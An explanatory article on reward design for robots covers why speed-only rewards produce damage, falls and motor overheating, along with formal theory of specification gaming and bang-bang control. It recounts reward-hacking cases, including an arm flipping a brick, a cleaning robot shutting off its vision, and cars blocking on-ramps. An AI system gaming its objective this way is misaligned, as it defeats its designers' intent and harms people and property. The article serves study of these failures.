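# Reward design for physical robots: why rewarding speed alone leads to damaged objects and falling machines

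## What a robot's reward function is, and what it means to game one

Reinforcement learning programs a machine by trial and error. An engineer writes a formula, called a reward function, that scores what the machine does, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the machine's behaviour until the scores stop improving. Reward design is the work of deciding what the formula should count. This decision matters a good deal for physical robots because they have mass, their motors overheat, their joints wear, and they work next to people and things that break. A reward that counts only how fast the robot moves or finishes leaves out all of these factors. Robots trained on such a reward tend to run their motors at full power, hit objects hard, lose their balance, or move in ways that are possible only because of errors in a simulator.

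### Policy, reward and return

At each time step, a learned controller reads the robot's sensors (joint angles, the tilt of the body, sometimes a camera image) and sends a command to the motors. The policy is the rule that maps the readings to the command, and today it is nearly always a neural network. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Lee, 2026) uses the example of a policy that updates 10 to 50 times a second, so each step lasts 20 to 100 milliseconds.

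At the end of each step the reward function produces one number. An episode is one attempt at the task, from the start to success, failure or a time limit, and the sum of the rewards over an episode is the return. Training consists of running many episodes and changing the network's parameters in the direction that raises the average return. Most algorithms shrink later rewards before adding them up. With a discount factor γ, a number just below 1, a reward that arrives k steps from now counts for γ^k of its face value:

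return = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + γ³·r₃ + …

Bora (2026), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, trained a simulated humanoid 1.91 m tall on one laptop. The policy commands 11 joints in the legs and waist 50 times a second, and the discount factor is 0.99. The simulator runs 2,048 copies of the robot in parallel. Each copy takes 24 steps, the algorithm updates the policy, and the cycle repeats about 13,500 times. The total is about 660 million steps, equivalent to five months of continuous operation for a single robot.

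Few laboratories would put a real humanoid through that, so engineers usually train the policy in a simulator and then copy it to the robot, a step called "sim-to-real transfer". The simulator is never exact. Lee points out that in many simulators no time passes while the policy computes its next command, whereas a real robot keeps moving. To keep the policy from depending on any one setting, engineers vary masses, friction, motor strength and delays during training, a technique called domain randomisation. The reward function normally isn't copied to the robot, so the policy runs without being scored and keeps producing the behaviour that scored well in training.

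### Rewards as weighted sums

Designers seldom want a single thing from a robot, and so they usually build the reward as a weighted sum:

r = w₁·r₁ + w₂·r₂ + … + wₙ·rₙ

Each term rᵢ measures something about the current step, and its weight wᵢ sets how much it counts relative to the other terms. *Space Robotics Bench* (2025), a collection of simulated tasks for robots in space, uses this form for every task, with positive terms for progress and negative ones for unsafe or wasteful behaviour. In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) describe how to write such a formula in stages. The designer defines the objectives, finds measurable variables for them, chooses which variables to keep as reward terms, and only then fits the weights.

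For most robots, the objectives fall into four groups: accuracy, stability, efficiency and safety. A designer can measure accuracy as the gap between commanded and actual velocity, in metres per second, and stability by how fast the body rolls and pitches, in radians per second. Efficiency can be measured by the energy the motors draw per metre travelled, in joules, and safety by the peak force at any contact, in newtons. These objectives conflict. A robot that stands still draws little power and hits nothing, but it goes nowhere. A robot that immediately corrects every small velocity error uses more energy and jerks its body about. Because the four quantities have different units, the formula uses weights to put them on a common scale and set how much each one counts.

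Current reward functions for walking have many terms. The one in *Shape Your Body* (2026), which covers robots of many builds, has 23: two for following a commanded velocity and turning rate, two small bonuses for staying "alive", and nineteen penalties. The main term is 2·exp(−e²/0.25), where e is the velocity error in metres per second. With a command of 1 m/s, a robot earns the full 2.0 at exactly that speed and 0.74 at either 0.5 or 1.5 m/s, because this term depends only on the size of the error.

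At full strength, the penalties include 2.0 for every self-collision, 2.0 times the square of the vertical speed, and 0.0001 times the square of the acceleration at the body's motion sensor. Even the small acceleration weight can produce a large penalty. A jolt of 100 m/s², about ten times gravity, incurs a penalty of 1.0, half the reward for perfect velocity tracking in the same step. *Path Planning and Reinforcement Learning-Driven Control of On-Orbit Free-Flying Multi-Arm Robots* (2026) explains that weights both bring quantities of different magnitude to a common scale and set priorities among them. So nobody can infer a designer's priorities from the weights alone, and choosing the weights is itself difficult.

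### Three rewards that pay only for speed

A speed-only objective rewards a robot for moving or finishing a task quickly and has no term for force, balance, energy or wear. It comes in three forms, and a designer can write one of them without noticing.

The simplest speed reward is proportional to forward velocity at every step, so the total over an episode of fixed length is proportional to the distance covered. In 20 seconds, a robot might receive 20 units at 1 m/s and 40 at 2 m/s, before discounting. Unlike the tracking term in *Shape Your Body*, this reward never levels off or falls as speed increases, so only the motors and physics limit it.

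A designer can also penalize time, for example by subtracting one point for every step until the robot reaches its goal. An attempt of 200 steps then returns −200 and an attempt of 100 steps returns −100, again before discounting. Textbooks use this reward for mazes, where it works well. On a robot, however, a crash usually ends the episode, so the penalties stop. A robot that drives into a wall after 5 steps gets a return of −5, which is higher than that of any longer successful run unless the designer adds a large enough bonus for arriving or penalty for crashing. *Decoupling Task and Behavior* (2026), whose test cases include a mobile robot that must reach a goal among obstacles, rejects step rewards between −1 and 0 because the policy might learn to crash immediately.

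In the third form, the robot receives a reward of 1 when it succeeds and nothing before then. Without discounting, the robot has no incentive to succeed sooner, as *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out. With discounting, the same reward favors speed, because every extra step lowers the value of success. At a discount factor of 0.99, success after 100 steps is worth 0.99^100, or about 0.37, at the start of the episode, while success after 200 steps is worth about 0.13.

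The incentive is strong enough to outweigh reliability. Suppose that a careful policy always succeeds in 200 steps, while a hasty one takes 100 steps and often drops the object, which ends the attempt with neither reward nor penalty. The careful policy has an expected return of 0.13. The hasty policy has a higher one as soon as it succeeds in more than 37% of its attempts, so training will favour a robot that fails three times in five over one that never fails. How far this goes depends on the discount factor:

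| Discount factor per step | Success after 100 steps is worth | Success after 200 steps is worth | Success rate above which the hasty policy scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discount) | 1.00 | 1.00 | none |
| 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 90% |
| 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 37% |

Designers often set the discount factor for reasons that have little to do with the task. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* notes that deep reinforcement learning generally trains more stably with a factor below 1, even when the objective involves no discounting. A factor chosen for stable training can therefore give the robot an unintended incentive to hurry.

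The effect of the discount factor γ also depends on the length of a step, since it applies per step and not per second. At γ = 0.99, a reward loses half its value in 69 steps, which takes 1.4 seconds for a policy that runs at 50 steps a second and 6.9 seconds for one that runs at 10. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025) derives the conversion, γ = e^(−λh), where h is the length of a step in seconds and λ is the rate at which value decays per second. An engineer who slows a policy from 50 to 10 steps a second has to lower γ from 0.99 to about 0.95 to keep the same discounting per second.

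In a task with no set end, such as walking on command, discounting makes later harm count for less. With the settings used for Bora's humanoid, a penalty five seconds in the future counts for 8% of what it would count for now. A policy that gains a little speed immediately but falls over later can therefore score better on the return than an observer would rate it.

### Specification gaming

A policy can score very well on any of these rewards and still be useless to the robot's owner. In *Specification gaming*, a post from the AI company DeepMind, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define specification gaming as behaviour that meets an objective as written but misses the outcome the designer intended. It is also commonly called reward hacking. Engineers train the robot on a proxy reward, which stands in for the true objective, and researchers have formally defined when such a proxy is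 hackable.

In the best-known robotic case, Popov, Heess and colleagues (*Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, 2017) wanted a simulated arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another within 7.5 seconds. The arm learned nothing when it was rewarded only for the finished stack, because random movement almost never produces one. They therefore tried adding smaller rewards for earlier stages. The published values were 0.125 for bringing the fingers to the brick, 0.25 for raising the brick at least 3 cm above the table, and 1 for the stack.

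Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot arm whose reward depended on the height of a red brick's bottom face while the arm was not touching the brick. The bottom face is high when the brick is stacked, but also when it lies upside down. The arm flipped the brick over and collected the reward without stacking anything.

The original paper, by Popov and colleagues, gives a shorter and slightly different account, attributing the flip to a grasping reward "calculated with the wrong reference point on the brick". In both accounts, the height of one point on the brick stood in for the position of the whole brick, and flipping the brick was the easier way to raise that point. Popov and colleagues also report an arm that did not stack the bricks, because it would have stopped receiving the grasping reward before the stacking reward arrived. Neither failure resulted from haste. Their final policies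 stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials, which fits Krakovna and colleagues' view that such failures come from the specification and not the learning algorithm.

A fuller specification, they suggest, would also require the top face of the red brick to be above its bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue brick. Both conditions are easy to leave out before seeing the flip. Lee warns robotics students that every reward term creates an incentive, and that a wrong sign, poor scaling or a missing failure condition can yield a high return without success at the task. He advises them to track success, broken constraints and each reward term separately, as well as the total. A speed-only reward is an example of missing conditions because, even if it measures speed well, it leaves out everything else the task requires.

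Unexpected behaviour is not in itself a fault, however. In the second game of its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, played a move on the fifth line of the board. Players learn as children the rule of thumb that this kind of move belongs on the third or fourth line, and some thought the human operator had made a mistake. The move, known as Move 37, helped AlphaGo win the game, and Go players now consider the idea reasonable. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which collects 26 anecdotes of surprising machine behaviour, argues that the same optimisation process produces both breakthroughs and exploits.

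Krakovna and colleagues likewise put Move 37 and the flipped brick on one spectrum, and they concede that they have no objective way to tell the two kinds of surprise apart. In Go, the score was complete because winning is the only goal. Robot rewards are rarely complete. A gait that nobody designed may save energy or wear out a gearbox, and an engineer cannot tell which from the return alone.

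## What happens to the things a reward leaves out

A reward that omits breakage neither encourages nor discourages breaking things, but on a physical robot care usually takes time. A robot that slows down before it sets a glass on a table may lose a second on each trip. A speed-only reward penalizes the lost second and gives no credit for the intact glass, so training removes the slow approach. Training sacrifices anything else the reward omits in the same way, however little time that saves.

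### Two policies for a delivery robot

Suppose that a robot carries objects across a room and that its engineers have trained two policies. Policy A takes 10 seconds per delivery and breaks 5% of the objects. Policy B takes 14 seconds and breaks 0.1%. A speed-only objective ranks A above B whatever the robot is carrying. To check that ranking, express the cost of a broken object in seconds of robot time and call it c. The average cost of a delivery is then:

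- Policy A: 10 + 0.05·c
- Policy B: 14 + 0.001·c

The two policies are equally good when 0.049·c = 4, so c is about 82 seconds. Policy A is better only if breaking an object matters less than losing 82 seconds. If the robot's time is worth $30 an hour, 82 seconds is worth about 68 cents, so A is the better choice for paper cups but not for most glass objects.

In an hour, A makes 360 deliveries and breaks 18 objects, while B makes 257 and breaks about one object every four hours. Rewarding only intact deliveries would not change the ranking, because A still completes 342 of them and the formula leaves out the value of the broken objects.

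Leaving a term out of a weighted sum is the same as giving it a weight of zero, so a reward that omits breakage doesn't penalize any amount of it. A third policy that took 9.9 seconds and broke 30% of the objects would rank above A.

However, some gains in speed make nothing else worse. A shorter route, for example, reduces both time and wear, and training on speed also produces improvements of this kind. An engineer who inspects the robot while it is still making these improvements will see it get faster without doing any harm.

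### A model of limited resources

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out when this kind of exchange must end badly. In its model, the state of the world s is a list of L attributes, and the designer's utility U rises whenever any attribute rises. The attributes compete for limited resources, expressed as a constraint C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with every attribute. Each attribute has a minimum value. The robot receives a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes, and it improves the proxy step by step towards the highest value the constraint allows.

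Their first result is that if the robot settles in some final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its floor. Suppose the robot has settled while an omitted attribute, such as gentle handling, is still above its floor. Lowering that attribute slightly frees some of the resource, which the robot can use to raise an attribute that the proxy counts, such as speed. The new state is feasible and has a higher proxy score, so the robot had not reached the maximum. The result holds however much the designer values gentle handling.

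Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that such an end state need not be bad, since the floor may be tolerable. Their main theorem gives two conditions under which the designer's utility eventually falls below any chosen level. The first is that the feasible states with at least a given utility form a compact set, which roughly means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. The second is that at least one omitted attribute has a low enough floor.

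The proof uses the same exchange. By compactness, some state has the highest proxy score among those the designer would still accept. From that state, giving up a little of the omitted attribute for a little more of a counted one raises the score above that maximum, so the new state cannot be acceptable. A robot that keeps improving its score must therefore leave the acceptable states at some point, whatever algorithm it uses.

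Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a system that ranks online content. It has four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is their sum, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1, diversity and well-being start at 7, and none can fall below zero. Utility is then 16. If the system optimises only revenue and engagement, utility first climbs to 20, when all four attributes stand at 5. It then drops to 14.1, as revenue and engagement reach 7.07 and the other two reach zero. They report an eventual loss of utility for every pair of attributes they had the system optimise.

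The condition about floors matters for robots because many losses are bounded. A cup can break only once, and the loss is limited to the price of the cup and the time to sweep it up, so policy A can be the right choice for cheap objects. This reasoning does not extend to a person standing in the robot's path, or to the robot's own gearbox if it is expensive and hard to replace.

### When a proxy is safe to optimise

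The resource model describes where a long optimisation ends. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, set a stricter test, which a proxy fails if any improvement in its score can make the true result worse. Write J₁(π) for the average return of policy π under one reward function and J₂(π) for its return under another. The two reward functions are hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ for which

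J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

The two rewards rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders. Policies A and B are such a pair if the penalty for a broken object is greater than 82 seconds.

One example is a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values the rooms equally, so the true reward is 1 per room. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms is hackable because it scores the attic alone at 1 and the bedroom plus the kitchen at 0, although the owner would rather have the two rooms cleaned. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom but omits the kitchen is safe. It never reverses the owner's order between two choices, though it sometimes scores them equally when the owner prefers one. Wrong weights can do the same harm as missing terms. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 3, a proxy that gives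 1 for each will rank the attic and bedroom together (truly 2.5) above the kitchen alone (truly 3).

The proxy that omits the kitchen is safe because the robot has few options. With three rooms to clean or skip, the robot has eight policies. If it can instead clean a room with some probability, the proxy becomes hackable. For example, one policy cleans the attic 60% of the time and does nothing else, which earns 0.6 under both the proxy and the true reward. Another cleans the attic 50% of the time and always cleans the kitchen, which earns 0.5 under the proxy but 1.5 under the true reward.

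Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds generally. Suppose a set of policies contains an open set, meaning that one can vary some policy slightly in every direction without leaving the set. Two rewards are then unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them is trivial, giving every policy the same score.

The result can be explained geometrically by describing each policy by how often it visits each state and takes each action there, with later visits discounted. The return is a linear function of these visit counts, so policies with equal return lie on flat, parallel surfaces. Two rewards that rank policies differently have surfaces at different angles, so from any interior point some small step raises the return under one reward and lowers it under the other. A speed-only objective scores some policies higher than others and ranks them differently from a designer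 who minds breakage, so it is always hackable over a set with such interior points.

The result still holds when only good policies are considered, meaning all policies within a fixed margin of the best proxy score, however small the margin. It does not hold for finite lists of policies, for which Skalse and colleagues stated that a useful unhackable proxy always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this statement by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. With only two policies, for example, a proxy that distinguishes them must rank them either as the true reward does or in the opposite order. Finite lists also describe robot training poorly, because training adjusts a neural network's parameters by small continuous amounts.

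### Side effects, loopholes and simulator errors

People use "reward hacking" for at least three kinds of failure, and the formal definitions encourage this by counting any loss of true reward, whatever its cause. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) treats side effects and reward hacking as separate problems. In its example of a side effect, a robot has to move a box across a room, and a vase of water is in its path. If the reward counts only the box, the robot will probably knock over the vase. The paper also describes a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way. In both cases the robot does its job but damages something the reward leaves out. A designer can add a penalty for knocking over the vase, but the room also contains electrical sockets, walls and other things the designer may not think to list.

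"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" illustrates reward hacking in the narrower sense with a hypothetical cleaning robot that earns reward when it sees no mess, so it shuts off its vision. This loophole raises its score while the office stays dirty. A robot arm exploited a similar loophole when it flipped a Lego brick instead of stacking it.

In a simulator error, the reward formula may be good but the physics is wrong, so the policy depends on a motion that the simulator permits and the real world does not. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* covers reward hacking and the exploitation of a wrong model in one theory. It finds that the problem is worse for models, because the impossibility result for reward hacking carries over but the guarantee for finite lists of policies does not. For an engineer, the two failures are still distinct because they look different in a test and need different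 repairs.

| Failure | Score in the simulator | Score on the real robot | Does the robot do the task? | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side effect | High | High | Yes, with damage elsewhere | Price or limit the damage |
| Loophole | High | High | No | Measure the task better |
| Simulator error | High | Low | Often not | Correct or vary the simulated physics |

A speed-only objective mainly produces side effects. Speed is easy to measure accurately, and a robot that scores well on it is usually fast. The robot does the task quickly but breaks objects, falls or wears down its gears in the process.

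Loopholes appear when a reward uses speed as a substitute for another goal, such as arriving. One example is the robot that drives into a wall to stop a time penalty. Conversely, a robot rewarded for forward velocity in a task that ends on arrival earns more by driving around than by arriving. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a general version of this problem, in which even a slight proxy reward for a step that is useful only because it leads to the real goal can keep the agent from pursuing that goal. In its example, reaching the goal commits the agent to a long stretch with little reward, so the policy with the highest average reward stays at the intermediate step for good.

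Rewarding only speed also makes simulator errors more likely to matter, because the reward does not discourage the violent motions that simulators model least reliably.

Some side effects are unavoidable if a robot is to do its task. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) distinguishes avoidable side effects from unavoidable ones, and gives the example of a robot that dirties a rug by pushing a box across it. Policy B still breaks one object in a thousand. A designer who demanded no breakage at all might get a robot that never picks anything up, so it is more useful to ask what rate of damage is acceptable in return for getting the task done.

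### What changes when optimisation is limited

The theorems assume a lot about the optimiser. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the robot fully maximises its proxy. Skalse and colleagues consider every policy in a set, including many that training would never reach, and they acknowledge that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". They note that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change on the way, yet their definition still counts a mismatch between proxy and true reward in that case.

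Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often optimising a proxy reward more strongly lowers the true reward. They generated small artificial environments, such as grids, trees and random networks of states, and randomly drew a true reward and a second reward for each. They blended the two in different proportions to make proxies, some close to the true reward and some far from it, then optimised each proxy with increasing strength. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose at first and later fell.

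The 19.3% figure is not an estimate for robots, because the proxies were random blends, whereas a speed-only reward omits specific costs that tend to rise with speed. The figure also includes drops of any size. Pan and colleagues, whose work Skalse and colleagues cite, built proxies by hand for more realistic settings, and optimisation led to reward hacking in 5 of 9 cases.

One remedy is to stop training before the true reward starts to fall. Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule that provably avoids this decline. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) also supports the idea, proving that the true reward has at most one turning point for families of output distributions with a single setting for optimisation strength. An engineer who could measure the true reward would then have only one peak to find. However, the proof concerns language models, and a robot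 policy changes in many ways at once during training.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) proves a related bound based on distance. If the error in the proxy is at most ε(d) for any policy at distance d from the starting policy, then training that keeps the policy within distance D cannot open a gap larger than ε(D). The proof is one line, but finding ε for a real reward is difficult, and the paper treats that as a separate empirical problem.

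Designers also revise their rewards repeatedly, as they find situations in which the current one produces the wrong behaviour. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, object to treating a reward as fixed once it is written. Their method speeds up these revisions by searching for environments in which the current reward is likely to fail and showing them to the designer during development. In a simplified driving task, where a car must merge into the leftmost lane among other cars and obstacles, the method improved behaviour in unseen environments faster than the alternatives they tried.

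Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model only partly supports correcting the reward as failures appear. If the robot can wreck an omitted attribute for a negligible gain, the best guaranteed outcome comes from switching it off immediately. The designer can do better if the robot gives up omitted attributes only when it turns the freed resources into proxy gains. The proxy should then contain the attributes whose change affects utility most per unit of resource, so that small improvements in the proxy also raise utility. As the robot breaks more objects, preventing breakage becomes more important and should be added to the proxy. On hardware, each such failure may destroy an object or a robot, which is a reason to look for failures in simulation first.

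### Average speed as a proxy for traffic flow

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, think that the definition of Skalse and colleagues is too strict. Designers choose a proxy because it tracks the true objective in the behaviour they have in mind. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore start from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, and require only that the proxy and true reward be positively correlated over the situations that arise under that policy. In their definition, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition, describing it as less strict than the earlier one, and proves that its repaired rewards rule out hacking in this sense.

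In one test case, a traffic simulator, a few autonomous cars help regulate a larger number of human drivers. The true reward is the negative of everyone's total commuting time, and average speed is a reasonable proxy because faster cars mean shorter commutes in normal traffic. When optimised for average speed, the autonomous cars blocked the on-ramps to the highway. Highway traffic moved freely and average speed rose, while the cars on the ramps stood still.

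The median true reward over five training runs fell from −2,280 under the base policy to −57,380, about 25 times worse. The cars on the highway did go faster, but this left the cars on the ramp worse off, so whether to call the result a side effect or a loophole depends on how one defines the task.

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove when a proxy gain is trustworthy. Measure the gain in standard deviations of the proxy reward under the base policy. The true reward is sure to improve if

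proxy gain > √((1 − r²)·χ²),

where χ² measures how far the new policy's visits to states and actions depart from those of the base policy. Suppose that r is 0.9 and that a robot spends half its time at speeds which the base policy uses 1% of the time, with everything else in proportion. Then χ² is about 24, and the proxy gain has to exceed 2.1 standard deviations before the guarantee applies.

Training with a penalty on this departure gave a true reward of −1,150 in the traffic simulator, better than the base policy and close to the −930 from training on the true reward itself. But these results are for the best of several penalty strengths, and ranking the strengths required the true reward, which a designer normally does not have.

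Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, avoid that step. They train the policy against the worst true reward that is still consistent with the assumed correlation, r. Across five environments, including traffic, their policies had better worst-case returns than those of Laidlaw and colleagues. Someone still has to choose r, and they report that no principled method exists for doing so. They tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case return, choosing r = 0.3 for traffic and r = 0.9 for blood glucose control.

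Both methods have a more serious limit for robots meant to go faster, because their guarantees cover only policies that stay within the states and actions the base policy sometimes visits. A robot that moves faster than its base policy ever did is outside that range, where the correlation gives no information about the true reward. Liu and colleagues exclude such trajectories from their worst-case scores and report separately how often they occur. None of the five environments involves a robot with motors, contacts or a need to balance.

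### What the theorems cannot predict

None of this work predicts how much a given robot will break. The delivery example needed two breakage rates and two delivery times as inputs, which can't be derived from the theorems. The resource model implies that an attribute left out of the reward falls to its minimum if the optimisation converges, but it doesn't give the order in which attributes fall or the amount of training this takes. Hackability means that some change of policy within a set would raise the reward while worsening the result on the true objective, but it doesn't establish whether training will make that change.

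Two arms trained on the same speed-only reward can therefore do very different amounts of harm. A light arm with padded fingers may reach its top speed without cracking a glass because its motors are too weak to break one. A heavy arm with strong motors may break a glass on its first fast reach. The difference comes from torque, mass, stiffness and friction, none of which appears in the theorems.

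## Why the fastest policy runs the motors at full power

Every motor has a largest command it can follow in each direction. The quickest way to move a load is usually to hold the command at one limit and then switch to the other, which is called bang-bang control. Mathematicians worked out why in the 1950s and 1960s, and the same reasoning applies to a learned policy rewarded only for speed.

### A one-metre move

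Suppose a robot hand must travel 1 m in a straight line, starting and ending at rest, and its motor can accelerate it at no more than 10 m/s² in either direction. The fastest motion accelerates at the limit for the first half metre and brakes at the limit for the second. Each half takes 0.316 s, so the whole move takes 0.63 s, and the hand passes the midpoint at 3.16 m/s.

If the motion can take 50% longer, 0.95 s, the least-effort version, measured by the integral of squared acceleration, has an acceleration that falls linearly from 6.7 to −6.7 m/s². The hand's speed peaks at 1.58 m/s, half the earlier peak, so its peak kinetic energy is a quarter of what it was. The integral drops from about 63 to 14 m²/s³.

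Most of this saving comes from the extra time. A bang-bang move stretched to 0.95 s needs 4.4 m/s², and its integral is 18.7. For a given shape of motion, effort is inversely proportional to the cube of the time. Switching to the smooth shape then cuts the remaining effort by a quarter.

### Why the best command lies at a limit

The derivation here follows Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, who start by splitting the robot's motion into drift and command:

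ds/dt = f(s) + g(s)·a

Here s is the state and a is the command. The drift f(s) is how the state changes when the command is zero, and g(s) is the effect of one unit of command. The hand's state is its position x and velocity v. Its position drifts at rate v, and the command changes only the velocity, so dx/dt = v and dv/dt = a.

The optimal policy maximises the integral of r(s) − c(a) over time, where r(s) is the reward for state s and c(a) is the penalty for motor command a. With a pure time penalty, r is −1 per second until the hand arrives, and c is zero.

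A command affects every later state, which makes the problem look hard. The Hamiltonian turns it into a separate choice at each instant:

H = r(s) − c(a) + p·(f(s) + g(s)·a)

The costate p has one entry for each state variable. Each entry measures how much the remaining return would rise if that variable were slightly larger now. By Pontryagin's maximum principle, the command maximises H at every instant of an optimal motion.

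When c is zero, the command a appears only in the term p·g(s)·a, which is linear in a. The best command is therefore the upper limit when p·g(s) is positive and the lower limit when it is negative. A moderate command can be equally good only when p·g(s) is zero.

For the hand, p·g(s) is the value of a little extra velocity. In the minimum-time problem, this value changes linearly with time, so it can change sign only once. Extra velocity helps at first and hurts later, because the hand has to stop. The command therefore switches once, at the midpoint by symmetry.

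This argument requires only that the reward not penalise motor commands; the reward need not include speed. A reward for matching a walking speed also favours full power until the robot reaches that speed, after which a moderate command can hold it. A reward proportional to forward velocity has no target speed, so it continues to favour full power.

The proof assumes that time is continuous, nothing is random and the robot's motion responds linearly to the command. Real policies act in discrete steps, but Seyde and colleagues found that the steps in their benchmarks were short enough for the continuous result to be a good approximation. Many walking policies output target joint angles instead of torques. A standard joint controller then applies a torque proportional to the difference between the target and actual angles, so the response is still linear, at least until the motor reaches its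 torque limit.

### What a charge on the command changes

With an absolute-value penalty, c = k·|a|, the part of H that depends on the command is two straight lines that meet at zero. The best command is zero when a change in velocity is worth less than k, and is still one of the limits when it is worth more. The hand therefore accelerates fully, coasts and then brakes fully, which control engineers call bang-off-bang.

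A squared penalty on the command, c = k·a², turns the line into a curve with a single peak at a = p·g(s)/(2k). The best command is then proportional to the value of extra velocity, and it reaches a limit only when that value is large.

| Motion over 1 m | Time | Peak speed | Peak acceleration | Integral of squared acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest, no charge | 0.63 s | 3.16 m/s | 10 m/s² | 63 |
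| Same shape, stretched | 0.95 s | 2.11 m/s | 4.4 m/s² | 18.7 |
| Absolute-value charge | 0.95 s | 1.21 m/s | 10 m/s² | 24 |
| Squared charge | 0.95 s | 1.58 m/s | 6.7 m/s² | 14 |

The absolute-value penalty gives the lowest peak speed but keeps the sudden jumps in torque. Even a squared penalty must be weighted heavily enough to soften the start and stop. If k is the number of extra seconds the designer would accept to reduce the integral by one unit, the smooth move in the table corresponds to k = 0.0225. Below k = 0.01, the hand still starts and stops at the full 10 m/s².

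In *Guidance & Control Networks for Time-Optimal Quadcopter Flight*, Origer, De Wagter and colleagues (2023) minimised a combination of flight time and energy (squared motor command) for a small four-rotor drone, shifting the weighting in steps from energy alone to time alone. On one trajectory, the energy-optimal flight took 1.65 s with smooth commands, while the time-optimal flight took 1.2 s and kept at least one rotor at a limit throughout.

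Neural networks trained to imitate the optimal commands had a mean error of about 1% for the energy-optimal flights and 8% for the time-optimal ones, because abrupt switches are hard for a network to reproduce. The faster flights also left less spare power for correcting errors. At the two settings closest to pure speed, stable flight was hard to maintain even in a simulation with no disturbances.

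### Learned policies that use only the extremes

Reinforcement learning doesn't solve Pontryagin's equations, so experiments are needed to show whether it arrives at bang-bang control. An ordinary policy for continuous control is Gaussian, meaning that it outputs the centre and width of a bell curve for each motor, and during training it samples the command from that curve. Seyde and colleagues replaced the bell curve with a weighted coin flip between the largest and smallest commands, so their policies could choose nothing in between.

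They trained both kinds of policy with four algorithms (PPO, SAC, MPO and DreamerV2) on simulated tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard benchmark. The tasks included balancing a pole on a cart, spinning an object with a finger, and walking or running with two-legged and four-legged bodies. The policies restricted to extreme actions generally performed about as well as the Gaussian ones. Exceptions included SAC on the cart task and DreamerV2 on the finger task.

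The Gaussian policies could use moderate commands but often used extreme ones. Over 1,000 steps of the finger, walker and quadruped tasks, their commands clustered at the limits. On a version of the cart task where the reward penalized effort, the policy swung the pole up with extreme commands and then balanced it with commands near zero. Seyde and colleagues also trained policies that could use only the two extreme commands to imitate trained Gaussian policies, and the copies did surprisingly well on every task except the humanoid.

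They next changed the walker and quadruped rewards to penalize large commands and changes between commands. The commands became smaller and smoother, as intended, but the gaits became only slightly more robust, and the quadruped scored lower on the original task.

The penalties also interfered with exploration. When a task rewards only success, an untrained policy is penalized for moving long before it finds any reward, and it can minimize the penalty by staying still. With sparse rewards and a penalty on commands, both the Gaussian policies and the policies with an added "off" setting ended with returns of zero. The policies limited to the two extreme commands solved the same tasks because they could not stay still.

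All of this took place in simulation, and the best hardware evidence since then comes from racing drones. In *SkyDreamer*, Verraest, Bahnam and colleagues (2025) report that their policies converged to nearly bang-bang motor commands, which can overheat or burn out real motors. After they added a smoothness term to the training loss, the drone still reached 21 m/s and accelerations of 6 g.

In *MonoRace*, Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026) had the same trouble with an early policy that overheated its motors, so they added a penalty on changes in motor command. Their system later beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament in Abu Dhabi in 2025. Of the six policies they trained for the event, only the two fastest had the penalty. The policies also differed in other settings, so the penalty may not be what made those two faster, but it didn't keep them from winning.

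Direct control of the motors can also gain less on a real machine than in simulation. In *End-to-end Reinforcement Learning for Time-Optimal Quadcopter Flight*, Ferede, De Wagter and colleagues (2023) rewarded progress through a course of gates, with no penalty on motor commands. They compared a network that commanded the rotors directly with one that sent commands to a conventional controller, which has to keep some power in reserve. The direct network finished six laps 1.39 s sooner in simulation. In real flights it finished 0.05 s sooner on average, with a total time of about 17.4 s.

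### Heat, wear, vibration and overshoot

A motor's windings produce heat at a rate equal to the current squared times their resistance, and torque is roughly proportional to current, so doubling the torque roughly quadruples the heat. If the hand repeats its move without pausing, the fastest motion heats the motor 6.8 times as quickly as the smooth one, ignoring friction and gravity. In the simplest thermal model, a motor's final temperature rise is proportional to its average heating, so a motor that settles at 15 °C above room temperature with the smooth motion would approach about 100 °C above it with the fast one.

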